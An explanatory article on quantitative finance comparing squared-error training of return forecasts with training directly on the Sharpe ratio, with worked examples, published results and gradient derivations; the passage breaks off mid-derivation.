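# Training return forecasts on the Sharpe ratio and other economic objectives instead of squared error

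## From return forecasts to Sharpe ratios

A return forecast estimates how much an asset, such as a share, a bond or a currency, will gain or lose over a coming period. Funds, banks and academic economists make these forecasts with statistical models that range from a regression on one variable to neural networks with hundreds of inputs. Most forecasters choose the model's parameters to minimize the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. They then use the forecasts to decide what to hold, and judge the results by the money they make, most often by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the riskless interest rate by the variability of that return. The alternative is to fit the model to the same measure they use to judge the results.

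### Inputs, forecast, position

At the end of month $t$ an investor knows some inputs $x_t$: past returns, interest rates, the ratio of share prices to company earnings. A model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ turns them into a forecast $f_t = f_\theta(x_t)$ of next month's excess return,

$$r_{t+1} = R_{t+1} - R^{f}_{t+1},$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the asset's percentage gain and $R^{f}_{t+1}$ is the interest on a riskless investment such as a Treasury bill. The subtraction has a practical meaning. Someone who borrows at the riskless rate to buy the asset puts in no money and earns exactly the excess return, and according to CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, William Sharpe's original version of the ratio assumed financing of this kind.

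The squared error of one forecast is $(r_{t+1} - f_t)^2$, and squared-error training minimises its average over the data. The average is in squared percentage points, which nobody reads easily, so researchers usually report the out-of-sample R-squared. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, define it as

$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - \bar r_t)^2},$$

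where $\hat r_t$ is the model's forecast for month $t$ and $\bar r_t$ is the average of all returns up to the month before. A positive value means that the model had a smaller average squared error than someone who always forecast the historical average. Zero means a tie.

Good out-of-sample R² values are tiny. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, forecast the monthly returns of nearly 30,000 individual stocks between 1957 and 2016. Their best methods, decision trees and neural networks, reached between 0.33 and 0.40 per cent, measured against a forecast of zero instead of the historical average. For the S&P 500 index, the same methods reached 1.08 to 1.80 per cent. These models therefore left more than 98 per cent of the variation in monthly returns unexplained.

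An investor turns a forecast $f_t$ into a position using a rule $w_t = g(f_t)$, where $w_t$ is the amount held as a fraction of the investor's capital. A positive $w_t$ is a long position, in which the investor owns the asset and gains when it rises, and a negative $w_t$ is a short position, in which the investor has sold a borrowed asset and gains when it falls. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (Barendse and Cheng, 2026) gives two common rules. In market timing, the investor holds an index in proportion to its forecast return. In a long-short decile portfolio, the investor ranks all the stocks by forecast, buys the top tenth in equal amounts and shorts the bottom tenth. The decile rule uses only the order of the forecasts and ignores their size.

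With several assets, the portfolio's excess return is the sum of position times return,

$$p_{t+1} = \sum_i w_{i,t}\, r_{i,t+1}.$$

The investor chooses $w_{i,t}$ before seeing $r_{i,t+1}$. Turnover, $\sum_i |w_{i,t} - w_{i,t-1}|$, measures how much trading it takes to move from last month's positions to this month's. Because trading costs money, *DeePM* (Wood, Roberts and Zohren, 2026), which builds a neural network to trade 50 futures and currency contracts, subtracts a charge from each day's gain. The charge is proportional to the change in each position, with a higher rate for assets that are harder to trade.

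At the end of the chain stands the performance measure. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, and the Sharpe ratio is

$$SR = \frac{\text{average of } p_t}{\text{standard deviation of } p_t}.$$

The numerator of Sharpe's original ratio was an expected return. People estimate it from a track record, which contains only the returns that happened to occur.

Doubling every position doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the Sharpe ratio, so the ratio doesn't change. Paulsen and Söhl (2017), in *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion*, consider this invariance to leverage one of the ratio's advantages, because a cautious investor and a bold one can agree on which strategy is better and differ only in how much of it to hold.

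### Six months through the pipeline

Suppose a model forecasts the monthly excess return of an invented stock index, and an investor times the market by holding the index in proportion to the forecast. A forecast of 1 per cent means investing all the capital in the index. A forecast of 0.5 per cent means a position of 0.5, or half the capital, and a forecast of −0.5 per cent means a short position of the same size.

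| Month | Forecast (%) | Position | Index excess return (%) | Squared error | Portfolio return (%) | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 6.25 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 2.25 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −2 | 9.00 | −2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 30.25 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 |

The squared errors add up to 49.75. For simplicity, suppose the historical average return stayed at 0.5 per cent. Forecasting 0.5 per cent every month would have given squared errors totalling 51.5, so the out-of-sample R-squared is 1 − 49.75/51.5, or 3.4 per cent. That is about twice the best figure Gu and colleagues found for the S&P 500, but six months of data are far too few to take it seriously.

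The portfolio returns average 0.5 per cent a month with a standard deviation of 1.87 per cent (dividing by $n-1$), so the monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.5/1.87 = 0.27. An investor who held the index would also have averaged 0.5 per cent, but with a standard deviation of 3.21 per cent and therefore a Sharpe ratio of 0.16. The strategy's advantage in this example comes entirely from its lower volatility.

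Total turnover is 5.0, counting the first purchase. If trading costs 0.1 per cent of the amount traded, the average return drops to 0.42 per cent and the monthly Sharpe ratio to 0.22.

Doubling all the forecasts also doubles the positions and leaves the Sharpe ratio before costs at 0.27. But the squared errors rise to 52, slightly more than the benchmark's 51.5, so the R-squared turns negative.

### Annualising the ratio

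A monthly 0.27 and a daily 0.27 describe very different strategies, so people quote Sharpe ratios per year. Over twelve months the average return adds up to twelve times the monthly average. If the months are independent of one another, the variances add up too, so the yearly standard deviation is $\sqrt{12}$ times the monthly one. Dividing gives

$$SR_{\text{year}} = \frac{12}{\sqrt{12}}\, SR_{\text{month}} = \sqrt{12}\; SR_{\text{month}}.$$

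For daily returns the factor is $\sqrt{252}$, because by convention a year has 252 trading days. The example's strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.93, and the index has one of 0.54. Sharpe ratios from here on are annual unless stated otherwise.

Multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by $\sqrt{12}$ to annualize it assumes that returns are independent, identically distributed and additive across periods, although returns actually compound. Rivin (2018), in *What is the Sharpe Ratio, and how can everyone get it wrong?*, notes that seasonal patterns and momentum violate the first two assumptions, but not badly in Rivin's view. The size of the error depends on the strategy. If each month's return has a correlation of 0.2 with the next month's and none with later ones, the yearly variance is 16.4 times the monthly variance instead of 12 times, and the conversion overstates the annual Sharpe ratio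 by 17 per cent. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, found that correlation between months caused overstatements of as much as 65 per cent for hedge funds, and that correcting for it changed the funds' ranking.

### How uncertain the ratio is

The average of $n$ independent returns has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The t-statistic, which tells how many standard errors the average lies from zero, is therefore

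$$t = \frac{\text{average}}{\sigma/\sqrt n} = \sqrt n \; SR,$$

with the Sharpe ratio and $n$ in the same unit of time. The six-month example has $t = \sqrt 6 \times 0.27 = 0.65$, where researchers conventionally ask for about 2.

With $n$ measured in years, a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 reaches $t = 2$ when $0.5\sqrt n = 2$, which takes 16 years. A ratio of 1 takes four years, and a ratio of 0.25 takes 64. Switching from monthly to daily data does not reduce the number of years, because the number of periods rises while the Sharpe ratio per period falls, and the two changes cancel.

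The rule is easy to check against the results of Wood and colleagues, whose test covers the 16 years from 2010 to 2025. A passive portfolio that held all 50 assets at equal risk had a Sharpe ratio of 0.50 and a t-statistic of 1.90, while their network had a Sharpe ratio of 0.93 and a t-statistic of 3.69. The rule gives t-statistics of 2.0 and 3.7, close to the reported values even though Wood and colleagues used a method that allows for correlation between days.

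For the ratio itself, Pav (2022), in *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio*, gives the approximate standard error

$$\text{s.e.}(SR) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 + SR^2/2}{n}},$$

again per period. The 1 comes from uncertainty about the average return and the $SR^2/2$ from uncertainty about the volatility. Monthly Sharpe ratios are so small that the second term hardly counts, and the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is then close to one divided by the square root of the number of years: 0.32 after ten years, 0.25 after sixteen. For the six invented months it is 1.4, around an estimate of 0.93.

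Estimates from real markets are no more precise. Pav's 95 per cent confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio of the US stock market over the ten years 2011 to 2020 runs from 0.37 to 1.64, a range that covers both mediocre and superb investments. The formula is also inexact because it assumes that returns are roughly normal. Strategies that make small steady gains and rare large losses have negatively skewed returns, which increase the error. In Pav's fuller version, a skewness of −1 and an excess kurtosis of 3 (a measure of how often extreme returns occur) add about 8 per cent to the standard error at an annual ratio of 0.5. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives the error for returns whose calm and turbulent days come in clusters.

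Many reports of Sharpe ratios give no estimate of their error. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists this first among five recurring mistakes. Barendse and Cheng add that the usual standard error treats the forecasts behind the portfolio's returns as known, although they were estimated from limited data. This estimation error also matters when inferring the Sharpe ratio that the inputs could support under a given position rule if the true expected returns replaced the estimates. Having a large number of stocks does not necessarily eliminate it.

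### Fitting on the past, testing on the future

All these numbers depend on the data used to compute them. In-sample data are the data the researcher used to fit the model's parameters. A Sharpe ratio computed on them overstates later performance, because the parameters were fitted partly to chance patterns in those data. Out-of-sample data come from a later period and play no part in the fitting.

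Most researchers keep a validation set between the training and test data. They do not fit parameters on it, but they use it to choose how flexible the model should be, when to stop training, and which of several versions to keep. Because these choices depend on the validation data, it can no longer serve as a clean test.

The result of a single split depends heavily on whether the test years happen to suit the model. The walk-forward test repeats the training and testing through time. Wood and colleagues use data starting in 1990. To trade from 2010, they train on the first nine-tenths of the earlier history, validate on the last tenth, and run the model unchanged for five years. Then they add those five years to the history, retrain from scratch, and test on the next block. They join the test blocks into one return series and compute its Sharpe ratio. At each step they train 50 copies of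 the network from different random starting points, keep the 25 with the best validation Sharpe ratio, and average their positions.

Each position in such a test uses only data that existed at the time, much as in live trading. But the researcher can run the whole test, change the model if the result is disappointing, and run it again. After enough rounds, the test years have become validation data too, and the result needs a correction for the number of attempts.

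### Two ways to fit the model

In two-stage training, the researcher first fits the forecast by a statistical loss, usually squared error,

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac1n \sum_t \big(r_{t+1} - f_\theta(x_t)\big)^2,$$

and then applies a separate position rule to the finished forecasts. Gu and colleagues worked this way. Their models forecast stock returns without any reference to a portfolio, and only afterwards did they use the forecasts to time the S&P 500. With neural-network forecasts the timing strategy had an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 0.77, against 0.51 for buying and holding the index.

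In direct training, the researcher picks the parameters for the trading result that they produce. With the Sharpe ratio as the economic objective, this means

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \; SR\big(\{\, g(f_\theta(x_t))\, r_{t+1} \,\}_t\big).$$

The forecast is now an intermediate step in the calculation, and some models skip it and output positions directly. For each asset, the network of Wood and colleagues outputs a number between −1 and 1 that sets the size and direction of the holding. Training adjusts the network's parameters to increase a version of the Sharpe ratio after costs. Other researchers use profit or an investor's utility instead of the Sharpe ratio.

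Suppose two researchers have the same inputs, kind of model, position rule and years of data, but one fits by squared error and the other by the Sharpe ratio. Which of them should expect the higher Sharpe ratio on data neither has used, and under what conditions? Agreeing that the Sharpe ratio is the right way to judge a forecast does not answer this question. Gu and colleagues judged their forecasts partly by Sharpe ratios but did not use the Sharpe ratio to fit them.

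## Why a more accurate forecast can earn less

A forecast can have a larger squared error than another and still earn more, because the position rule uses only part of the forecast. An investor who buys on every positive forecast and shorts on every negative one uses only the sign. The decile rule uses only the ranking, so adding 5 percentage points to every stock's forecast would greatly increase the squared error but leave the portfolio unchanged. Market timing uses relative size, so doubling the forecasts in the six-month example did not change the Sharpe ratio. In all three cases, squared error penalises errors in level and scale.

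### Four months, two forecasts

Suppose an index returns +4, −2, +3 and −1 per cent in four successive months. Forecast A is +0.5 per cent every month. Forecast B swings between large gains and large losses. Each month, an investor buys one unit if the forecast is positive and shorts one unit if it is negative.

| Month | Return (%) | Forecast A | Forecast B | B × 0.374 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +0.5 | +9 | +3.4 |
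| 2 | −2 | +0.5 | −6 | −2.2 |
| 3 | +3 | +0.5 | +8 | +3.0 |
| 4 | −1 | +0.5 | −5 | −1.9 |
| Mean squared error | | 6.75 | 20.5 | 0.3 |
| Total profit (points) | | 4 | 10 | 10 |

With A the investor is always long and earns 4 points, the same as holding the index. Although B's squared error is three times as large as A's, B gets every direction right, so the investor earns 10 points, the most anyone trading one unit could have made.

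To see where B's error comes from, write $\bar f$ and $\bar r$ for the average forecast and return, $s_f$ and $s_r$ for their standard deviations (dividing by $n$), and $\rho$ for the correlation between them. Then

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar f - \bar r)^2 + (s_f - \rho s_r)^2 + (1-\rho^2)\,s_r^2 .$$

The first term is the error in the forecast's level, and the second is the error in its scale. The third is the variation in returns that the forecast would miss even with the best level and scale. For B the terms are 0.25, 20.15 and 0.10, so 98 per cent of the error comes from scale, which doesn't affect a trader who looks only at the forecast's sign.

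Scale is easy to fix. The multiplier that minimises B's squared error is

$$c = \frac{\sum_t f_t r_t}{\sum_t f_t^2} = \frac{77}{206} = 0.374,$$

and multiplying every forecast by it cuts the error from 20.5 to 0.3. The signs stay the same, and so do the trades and the profit.

### Judging is one problem, fitting another

The example is a good argument against using squared error to choose between finished forecasts, but a much weaker one against fitting by squared error. If a model has B's information and a free multiplier, squared-error training sets the multiplier to 0.374, and the fitted forecast then beats A on both measures.

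In *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (2025), Tyralis and Papacharalampous make a general case for fitting a model with the same loss that will be used to evaluate its forecasts. A model trained on absolute error learns to predict the median, whereas one trained on squared error learns to predict the mean. When outcomes are skewed, the median and mean differ, and each model scores better under the loss it was trained on. The theory behind this result covers losses that add up over observations. Tyralis and Papacharalampous note that no comparable theory yet exists for measures that don't. The Sharpe ratio is one such measure, because it can't be computed for each month and then averaged.

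Squared-error training teaches a model to predict the average return given the inputs, and most position rules need something close to that. Whether positions based on these predictions also have the best Sharpe ratio depends on the position rule and on whether the model is flexible enough to represent that average.

### Treasury bills, corn and soybeans

Firms pay for professional forecasts even though naive models often do about as well on the usual error statistics. In *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, Leitch and Tanner (1991) argued that these statistics were a poor guide to the forecasts' value to firms. They calculated the profits from trading on forecasts of Treasury bill rates and compared those profits with the forecasts' errors.

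Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, report only a very weak relationship between profit and root mean squared error. The correlation was not significant and often had the wrong sign, meaning that forecasts with larger errors tended to earn more. Directional accuracy, the share of forecasts that get the direction of the move right, did correlate significantly with profit. Dorfman and McIntosh also cite two other studies, by Figlewski and Urich and by Hein and Spudeck, in which profit was unrelated to the size of the errors.

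Leitch and Tanner also suggested that, if their results held up, least-squares regression might be the wrong tool for many studies of economic behaviour. The correlations can't support that conclusion about how to fit models, because they only compare finished forecasts. They don't show what would have happened if a forecaster had refitted one model to maximise profit.

Directional accuracy is also an unreliable substitute for profit. In the four-month example, A is right half the time and earns 4 points. A forecast that is right in every month except the first is right 75 per cent of the time but earns only 2 points, because its one wrong call turns a gain of 4 into a loss of 4.

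Dorfman and McIntosh measured how much a given accuracy was worth in futures markets. They took the daily prices of corn and soybean contracts and generated artificial forecasts that were right a chosen percentage of the time, with the correct and incorrect days scattered at random. The simulated trader held one contract, long or short, and paid $50 for each purchase and sale together. They repeated each simulated year 5,000 times. For a trader with very little aversion to risk, they put these values on a year of trading at 1988 prices:

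| Directional accuracy | Corn | Soybeans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$6,181 | −$6,280 |
| 55% | −$1,699 | $6,421 |
| 60% | $2,503 | $18,775 |
| 100% | $36,975 | $120,361 |

Forecasts that were right 55 per cent of the time lost money in corn but made money in soybeans, because soybean prices moved by more dollars per contract and the trading costs were the same. Within a single market, a forecaster who is right when prices are turbulent earns more than an equally accurate one who is right when they are calm. *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* (2011) therefore recommends scoring a directional forecast by the size of the price move as well as its direction.

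### Scoring the decision

This reasoning leads to scoring the decisions that forecasts produce. Granger and Pesaran (1996), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation*, proposed judging forecasts by the average value the decision maker gets from them. The simplest setting has two possible states of the world and two possible actions.

Suppose the market will either rise or fall by 3 per cent, and an investor can buy it at a cost of 0.3 per cent or stay out. If $p$ is the probability of a rise, buying has an expected gain of

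$$3p - 3(1-p) - 0.3,$$

which is positive when $p$ exceeds 0.55. Now let the true probability be 0.6, so that the investor should buy. A forecaster who says 0.9 is far off, but the investor buys. A forecaster who says 0.54 is nearly right, and the investor stays out. Errors cost money only when they carry the forecast across the threshold, and the threshold depends on the investor's costs.

Meteorologists have worked this way for a long time. Their standard user can pay a cost $C$ to protect against bad weather or risk a loss $L$. *Predictability and Economic Value*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, gives the value of a set of forecasts to this user as

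$$V = \frac{\min(\alpha, o) - F\alpha(1-o) + H o(1-\alpha) - o}{\min(\alpha, o) - o\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha = C/L$, and $o$ is how often bad weather occurs. $H$ is the hit rate, the share of bad-weather days with a warning, and $F$ is the false alarm rate, the share of good days with a warning. Perfect forecasts have a value of 1, and forecasts that do no better than knowing $o$ have a value of 0. Two users with different $\alpha$ can rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders.

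For a user whose $\alpha$ equals $o$, the formula reduces to $H - F$, which meteorologists call the Kuipers score. Granger and Pesaran (1999), in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, linked this score to the market-timing tests that finance researchers use to check whether an investor can tell coming rises from coming falls. If a rise is the event to predict, forecast B has a Kuipers score of 1. Forecast A always predicts a rise, so its score is 0 despite its lower squared error. Granger and Pesaran complained that textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned decision theory.

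### What a small R-squared is worth

None of this makes accuracy worthless. When a forecast becomes more accurate because it contains new information, and the investor uses it properly, the Sharpe ratio goes up. Campbell and Thompson worked out by how much. They split the excess return into

$$r_{t+1} = \mu + x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run average, $x_t$ is the predictable part and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is noise. R² is the share of the variance that comes from $x_t$. Their investor values average return and dislikes variance, with risk aversion $\gamma$, and so holds an amount equal to the expected return divided by $\gamma$ times the variance.

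An investor who doesn't know $x_t$ holds a constant amount and earns an average excess return of $S^2/\gamma$, where $S$ is the Sharpe ratio of the market. An investor who knows $x_t$ holds more when it is high and less when it is low, and earns

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2}.$$

When $R^2$ and the Sharpe ratio $S$ are small, the proportional gain in average return is close to $R^2/S^2$. A small monthly $R^2$ therefore has to be compared with the squared monthly Sharpe ratio, which is also tiny. In US data since 1871, the monthly Sharpe ratio of stocks was 0.108, or 1.2 per cent when squared. The ratio of share prices to ten-year average earnings predicted monthly returns with an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.43 per cent, so using the forecast raises the average return by about 36 per cent (0.43/1.2). For an investor with a risk aversion of three, the gain is about 1.7 percentage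 points a year.

Part of the gain compensates for extra risk. The average return in these formulas grows with the square of the Sharpe ratio, so a 36 per cent higher return comes with a Sharpe ratio about 17 per cent higher (roughly 0.44 a year instead of 0.37) and 17 per cent more volatility. That is still a large reward for a forecast that leaves 99.57 per cent of the variation unexplained. Campbell and Thompson also warn that a regression with a large R² would be too profitable to believe.

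Their investor knows $x_t$ exactly, but a real forecaster has to estimate it, which adds error. A regression on a useless variable will on average have a negative out-of-sample R², because it requires estimating one more coefficient than the historical average does. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* reports that the R² remains negative even when returns are predictable, while simple portfolios built from the same variable have positive alphas on average. (Alpha is the average return left after allowing for the portfolio's exposure to the market.) These portfolios don't require a forecast on the right scale. They hold the market in proportion to how far the variable is from its past average, reverse the direction if that strategy has lost money so far, and adjust the size for volatility.

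### Foundation models on daily stock returns

The widest recent comparison of statistical and trading measures is *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* by Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025, updated November 2026). A time-series foundation model is a large neural network trained on many kinds of data, such as electricity use and web traffic, so that others can apply it to new series with little or no further training. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang tested models including Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM on next-day excess returns of US stocks from 2001 to 2023. They used some models as released, trained some further on stock returns ("fine-tuned"), and trained smaller versions from scratch on stock returns alone. The benchmark was CatBoost, a method based on decision trees.

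Each day they formed an equally weighted long-short decile portfolio from the forecasts. These are the results for models that saw the previous 512 trading days, with R² measured against a forecast of zero:

| Model | R² (%) | Direction right (%) | Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03 | 51.16 | 6.39 |
| Chronos, from scratch | −0.59 | 51.36 | 5.42 |
| TimesFM, from scratch | −14.75 | 51.12 | 3.61 |
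| Chronos, as released | −1.37 | 51.01 | 2.92 |
| TimesFM, as released | −2.80 | 49.82 | −0.18 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −1.89 | 50.27 | −0.32 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned | −146.79 | 49.97 | −0.73 |

Every R² in the table is negative, so forecasting zero every day would have produced a lower squared error than any of the seven models. Four of them still ranked stocks well enough to produce large Sharpe ratios. TimesFM trained from scratch had a far worse R² than fine-tuned Chronos but a far better Sharpe ratio. Toto, another pre-trained model, is the most extreme case. Its R² of −110.78 per cent means its squared error was more than twice that of a zero forecast, yet its Sharpe ratio was 6.10, almost as high as CatBoost's.

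Improving a model's R² could also lower its Sharpe ratio. With 252 days of history, fine-tuning raised the R² of Chronos from −2.49 to −1.85 per cent but cut its Sharpe ratio from 1.30 to 0.07. Directional accuracy was a better guide to profit than R², as Leitch and Tanner also found. In the table, the four models with directional accuracy above 51 per cent made money, and the three below 51 per cent lost money.

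Squared-error training finds the right scale for the data it fits, but a large model can still make forecasts that are much too extreme on new data. TimesFM trains on squared error, yet its squared error on new data was very high. Scaling the forecasts by a multiplier estimated on validation data would be a simple remedy.

Nobody could have earned these Sharpe ratios, because they leave out trading costs and the portfolios trade every day. At a cost of 0.4 per cent, the Sharpe ratio was negative for every model whose after-cost results Rahimikia and colleagues report. When they weighted stocks by market value instead of equally, CatBoost's ratio fell from 6.39 to 0.32, so most of the profit came from small companies. The ratios are best read as a measure of how well each model ranks stocks.

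### How accurate a noisy forecast must be

A forecast of zero is hard to beat on squared error, and Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the CZAR Loss*, calculated just how hard. They assume that returns $y$ follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the forecast is

$$\hat y = \rho y + \sigma_N \xi .$$

Here $\rho$ is the strength of the signal (no longer a correlation), $\sigma_N$ is the amount of noise, and $\xi$ is a standard normal variable independent of $y$. The probability of getting the direction right depends only on the ratio of signal to noise:

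$$DA = \frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\frac{\rho\sigma}{\sigma_N}.$$

The forecast's average squared error is $(1-\rho)^2\sigma^2 + \sigma_N^2$, and that of a zero forecast is $\sigma^2$. Setting them equal gives the weakest signal that breaks even, $\rho_{\min} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - (\sigma_N/\sigma)^2}$. Put into the formula for directional accuracy, this simplifies to

$$DA_{\min} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{\sigma_N}{\sigma}.$$

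To win, a forecaster needs to be right 51.6 per cent of the time when noise is a tenth as large as returns, 58.3 per cent when it is half as large, and 75 per cent when it is equally large. When noise is larger than returns, no forecast of this kind can win. The same thresholds apply to absolute error and to any other loss that grows with the size of the error and ignores its direction.

With $\sigma = 1$, a forecaster with a signal of 0.1 and noise of 0.5 gets the direction right 56 per cent of the time, which would be remarkable in most markets. But its squared error is 1.06, compared with 1 for always forecasting zero, so a ranking by squared error would wrongly put the zero forecast first.

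Pfeffer and colleagues argue that the same danger arises in training, because a model that learns from squared error shrinks its forecasts towards zero, and this destroys them as a signal of direction. But multiplying a forecast by a positive number doesn't change its sign. For the forecaster above, the multiplier that minimises squared error is 0.385, which lowers the error to 0.96 and leaves directional accuracy at 56 per cent. In the setting Pfeffer and colleagues use, any forecast that gets the direction right more than half the time has a lower squared error than a forecast of zero, given the right multiplier. Shrinkage does harm when it stops the model from learning the direction at all, and experiments are needed to show whether that happens in practice.

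Their remedy is a loss that treats errors differently depending on the direction of the true return. Let $z$ and $\hat z$ be the return and the forecast divided by recent volatility, let $\Delta = |\hat z - z|$, and let $b = 1/(1+\beta|z|)$. The part of the CZAR loss that matters for training is

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} (1-b)\,\Delta + \frac{\alpha}{2}\Delta^2 & \text{if the forecast is too small or has the wrong sign,}\\[2pt] b\,\frac{\alpha}{2}\Delta^2 & \text{if it has the right sign and is too large.}\end{cases}$$

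With the default settings ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta \approx 31$) and a true return of 2, a forecast of 1 has a loss of 1.48 and a forecast of 3 has a loss of 0.008. Squared error would give both forecasts the same loss. When the true return is zero, $b = 1$ and the loss is symmetric. CZAR is still a statistical loss, because it scores forecasts one at a time and does not include positions or profits.

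Pfeffer and colleagues compared squared error with CZAR on Bitcoin, using boosted decision trees to forecast returns over the next 15 minutes or the next hour. The spread of the squared-error forecasts was less than a tenth of the spread of actual returns, and the CZAR forecasts were more spread out. Overall directional accuracy was about the same. On moves larger than one standard deviation, the squared-error models got the direction right 49.9 per cent of the time at 15 minutes and 48.5 per cent at one hour, and the CZAR models between 50.1 and 56.1 per cent across both horizons, with a standard error of about 2 points. Trading on the sign of the 15-minute forecasts gave a Sharpe ratio before costs of 0.96 with squared error and between −0.95 and 7.09 with seven versions of CZAR. At one hour, the ratio was 1.29 with squared error and between 2.38 and 5.96 with CZAR.

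The Sharpe ratios are very noisy. The 15-minute test covers 21 days and the hourly test 83. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio is roughly one over the square root of the number of years, which gives about 4.2 for the 15-minute test and 2.1 for the hourly test. The accuracy on large moves is better evidence, though still modest.

Pfeffer and colleagues retrained the 15-minute CZAR models, but used a symmetric error measure on the validation data to choose the settings and decide when to stop. The forecasts shrank back to about a tenth of the true scale or less, and accuracy on large moves fell to around 50 per cent. A criterion that researchers use only to judge models can therefore still shape the fitted model, through the choice of settings and stopping point. These choices matter more if profit and squared error diverge during training, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio found in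 the 1990s. Training on squared error and choosing the final version by trading profit would show how much of the improvement requires a new training loss.

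## Training a model directly on the Sharpe ratio

Choey and Weigend trained a neural network directly on the Sharpe ratio in *Nonlinear Trading Models Through Sharpe Ratio Maximization* (1997), and the basic calculation has changed little since. Most of the practical trouble arises because the ratio is harder to optimise than squared error.

### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of past days. For asset $i$ on day $t$, the network of Wood and colleagues takes in the recent price history and puts out a number $a_{i,t}$, which can be of any size. The tanh function then squeezes this number into the range between −1 and 1:

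$$b_{i,t} = \tanh(a_{i,t}).$$

An output of 0.4 becomes 0.38, and an output of 3 becomes 0.995.

The next step is volatility scaling. Natural gas moves far more in a day than a Treasury note, so if the portfolio held equal amounts of both, its results would depend almost entirely on gas. Wood and colleagues therefore divide $b_{i,t}$ by $\hat\sigma_{i,t}$, an estimate of the asset's daily volatility that gives most weight to recent weeks. The position is $w_{i,t} = b_{i,t}/\hat\sigma_{i,t}$. Suppose corn has a daily volatility of 1.5 per cent and rises by 0.9 per cent. It has moved by 0.6 of its usual daily amount, and with $b = 0.38$ it contributes 0.23 to the portfolio. The portfolio return is the average over all $N$ assets, less trading costs:

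$$p_{t+1} = \frac1N \sum_i b_{i,t}\,\frac{r_{i,t+1}}{\hat\sigma_{i,t}} - \text{costs}.$$

With $n$ such returns in the batch, let $\bar p$ be their average and $\sigma_p$ their standard deviation. The loss is the negative of the annual Sharpe ratio,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sqrt{252}\;\frac{\bar p}{\sigma_p},$$

because optimisation software looks for a minimum. The software then works backwards through the calculation to find the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. It moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step begins with a new batch.

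### The effect of one day's return

To see what this training rewards, ask how the ratio would change if the return on a single day were slightly higher. Raising $p_t$ by a small amount raises the average by $1/n$ of that amount. It also changes the standard deviation, at a rate of $(p_t - \bar p)/(n\sigma_p)$. Putting both into the rule for differentiating a quotient gives

$$\frac{\partial SR}{\partial p_t} = \frac{1}{n\,\sigma_p}\left[\,1 - \frac{\bar p\,(p_t - \bar p)}{\sigma_p^2}\right].$$

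The 1 in the bracket is the benefit of a higher average, and the second term is the effect on volatility. For a profitable strategy, the bracket is larger than 1 on days with below-average returns and smaller than 1 on days with above-average returns. In the six-month example from the first section, the bracket is 1.43 for the month that lost 2 per cent and 0.57 for the month that gained 3 per cent. An extra tenth of a percentage point would therefore have improved the ratio two and a half times as much in the losing month as in the winning one.

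When a return is high enough, the bracket turns negative. This happens when

$$p_t > \bar p + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\bar p},$$

and training then tries to make that period less profitable. Take four monthly returns of 1, 1, 1 and 5 per cent. Their average is 2, their standard deviation is 1.73 and their ratio is 1.15. The threshold is 3.5, so the 5 lies above it. Cutting the 5 to a 4 lowers the average to 1.75 but the standard deviation to 1.30, and the ratio rises to 1.35. The investor has less money and a better Sharpe ratio.

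How often this happens depends on the Sharpe ratio, because the threshold is $1/SR$ standard deviations above the average return, with $SR$ measured per period. A strategy with an annual ratio of 1 has a daily ratio of 0.063, so training pushes a day's return down only if it is more than about 16 standard deviations above average. At an annual ratio of 5, which a flexible network can easily reach on its training data, the threshold falls to about 3 standard deviations. The effect therefore matters mostly when returns are measured over long periods, such as months, and for models that already overfit their training data.

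For a strategy that loses money on average, $\bar p$ is negative and the volatility term changes sign. More volatility then brings the ratio closer to zero, so the gradient pushes the model toward higher volatility. A network with random starting parameters will often begin in this state.

From the portfolio return, the chain rule leads back to the parameters. Before costs, the effect of the output $a_{i,t}$ on the next day's portfolio return is

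$$\frac{\partial p_{t+1}}{\partial a_{i,t}} = \frac1N\,\frac{r_{i,t+1}}{\hat\sigma_{i,t}}\,\big(1 - b_{i,t}^2\big).$$

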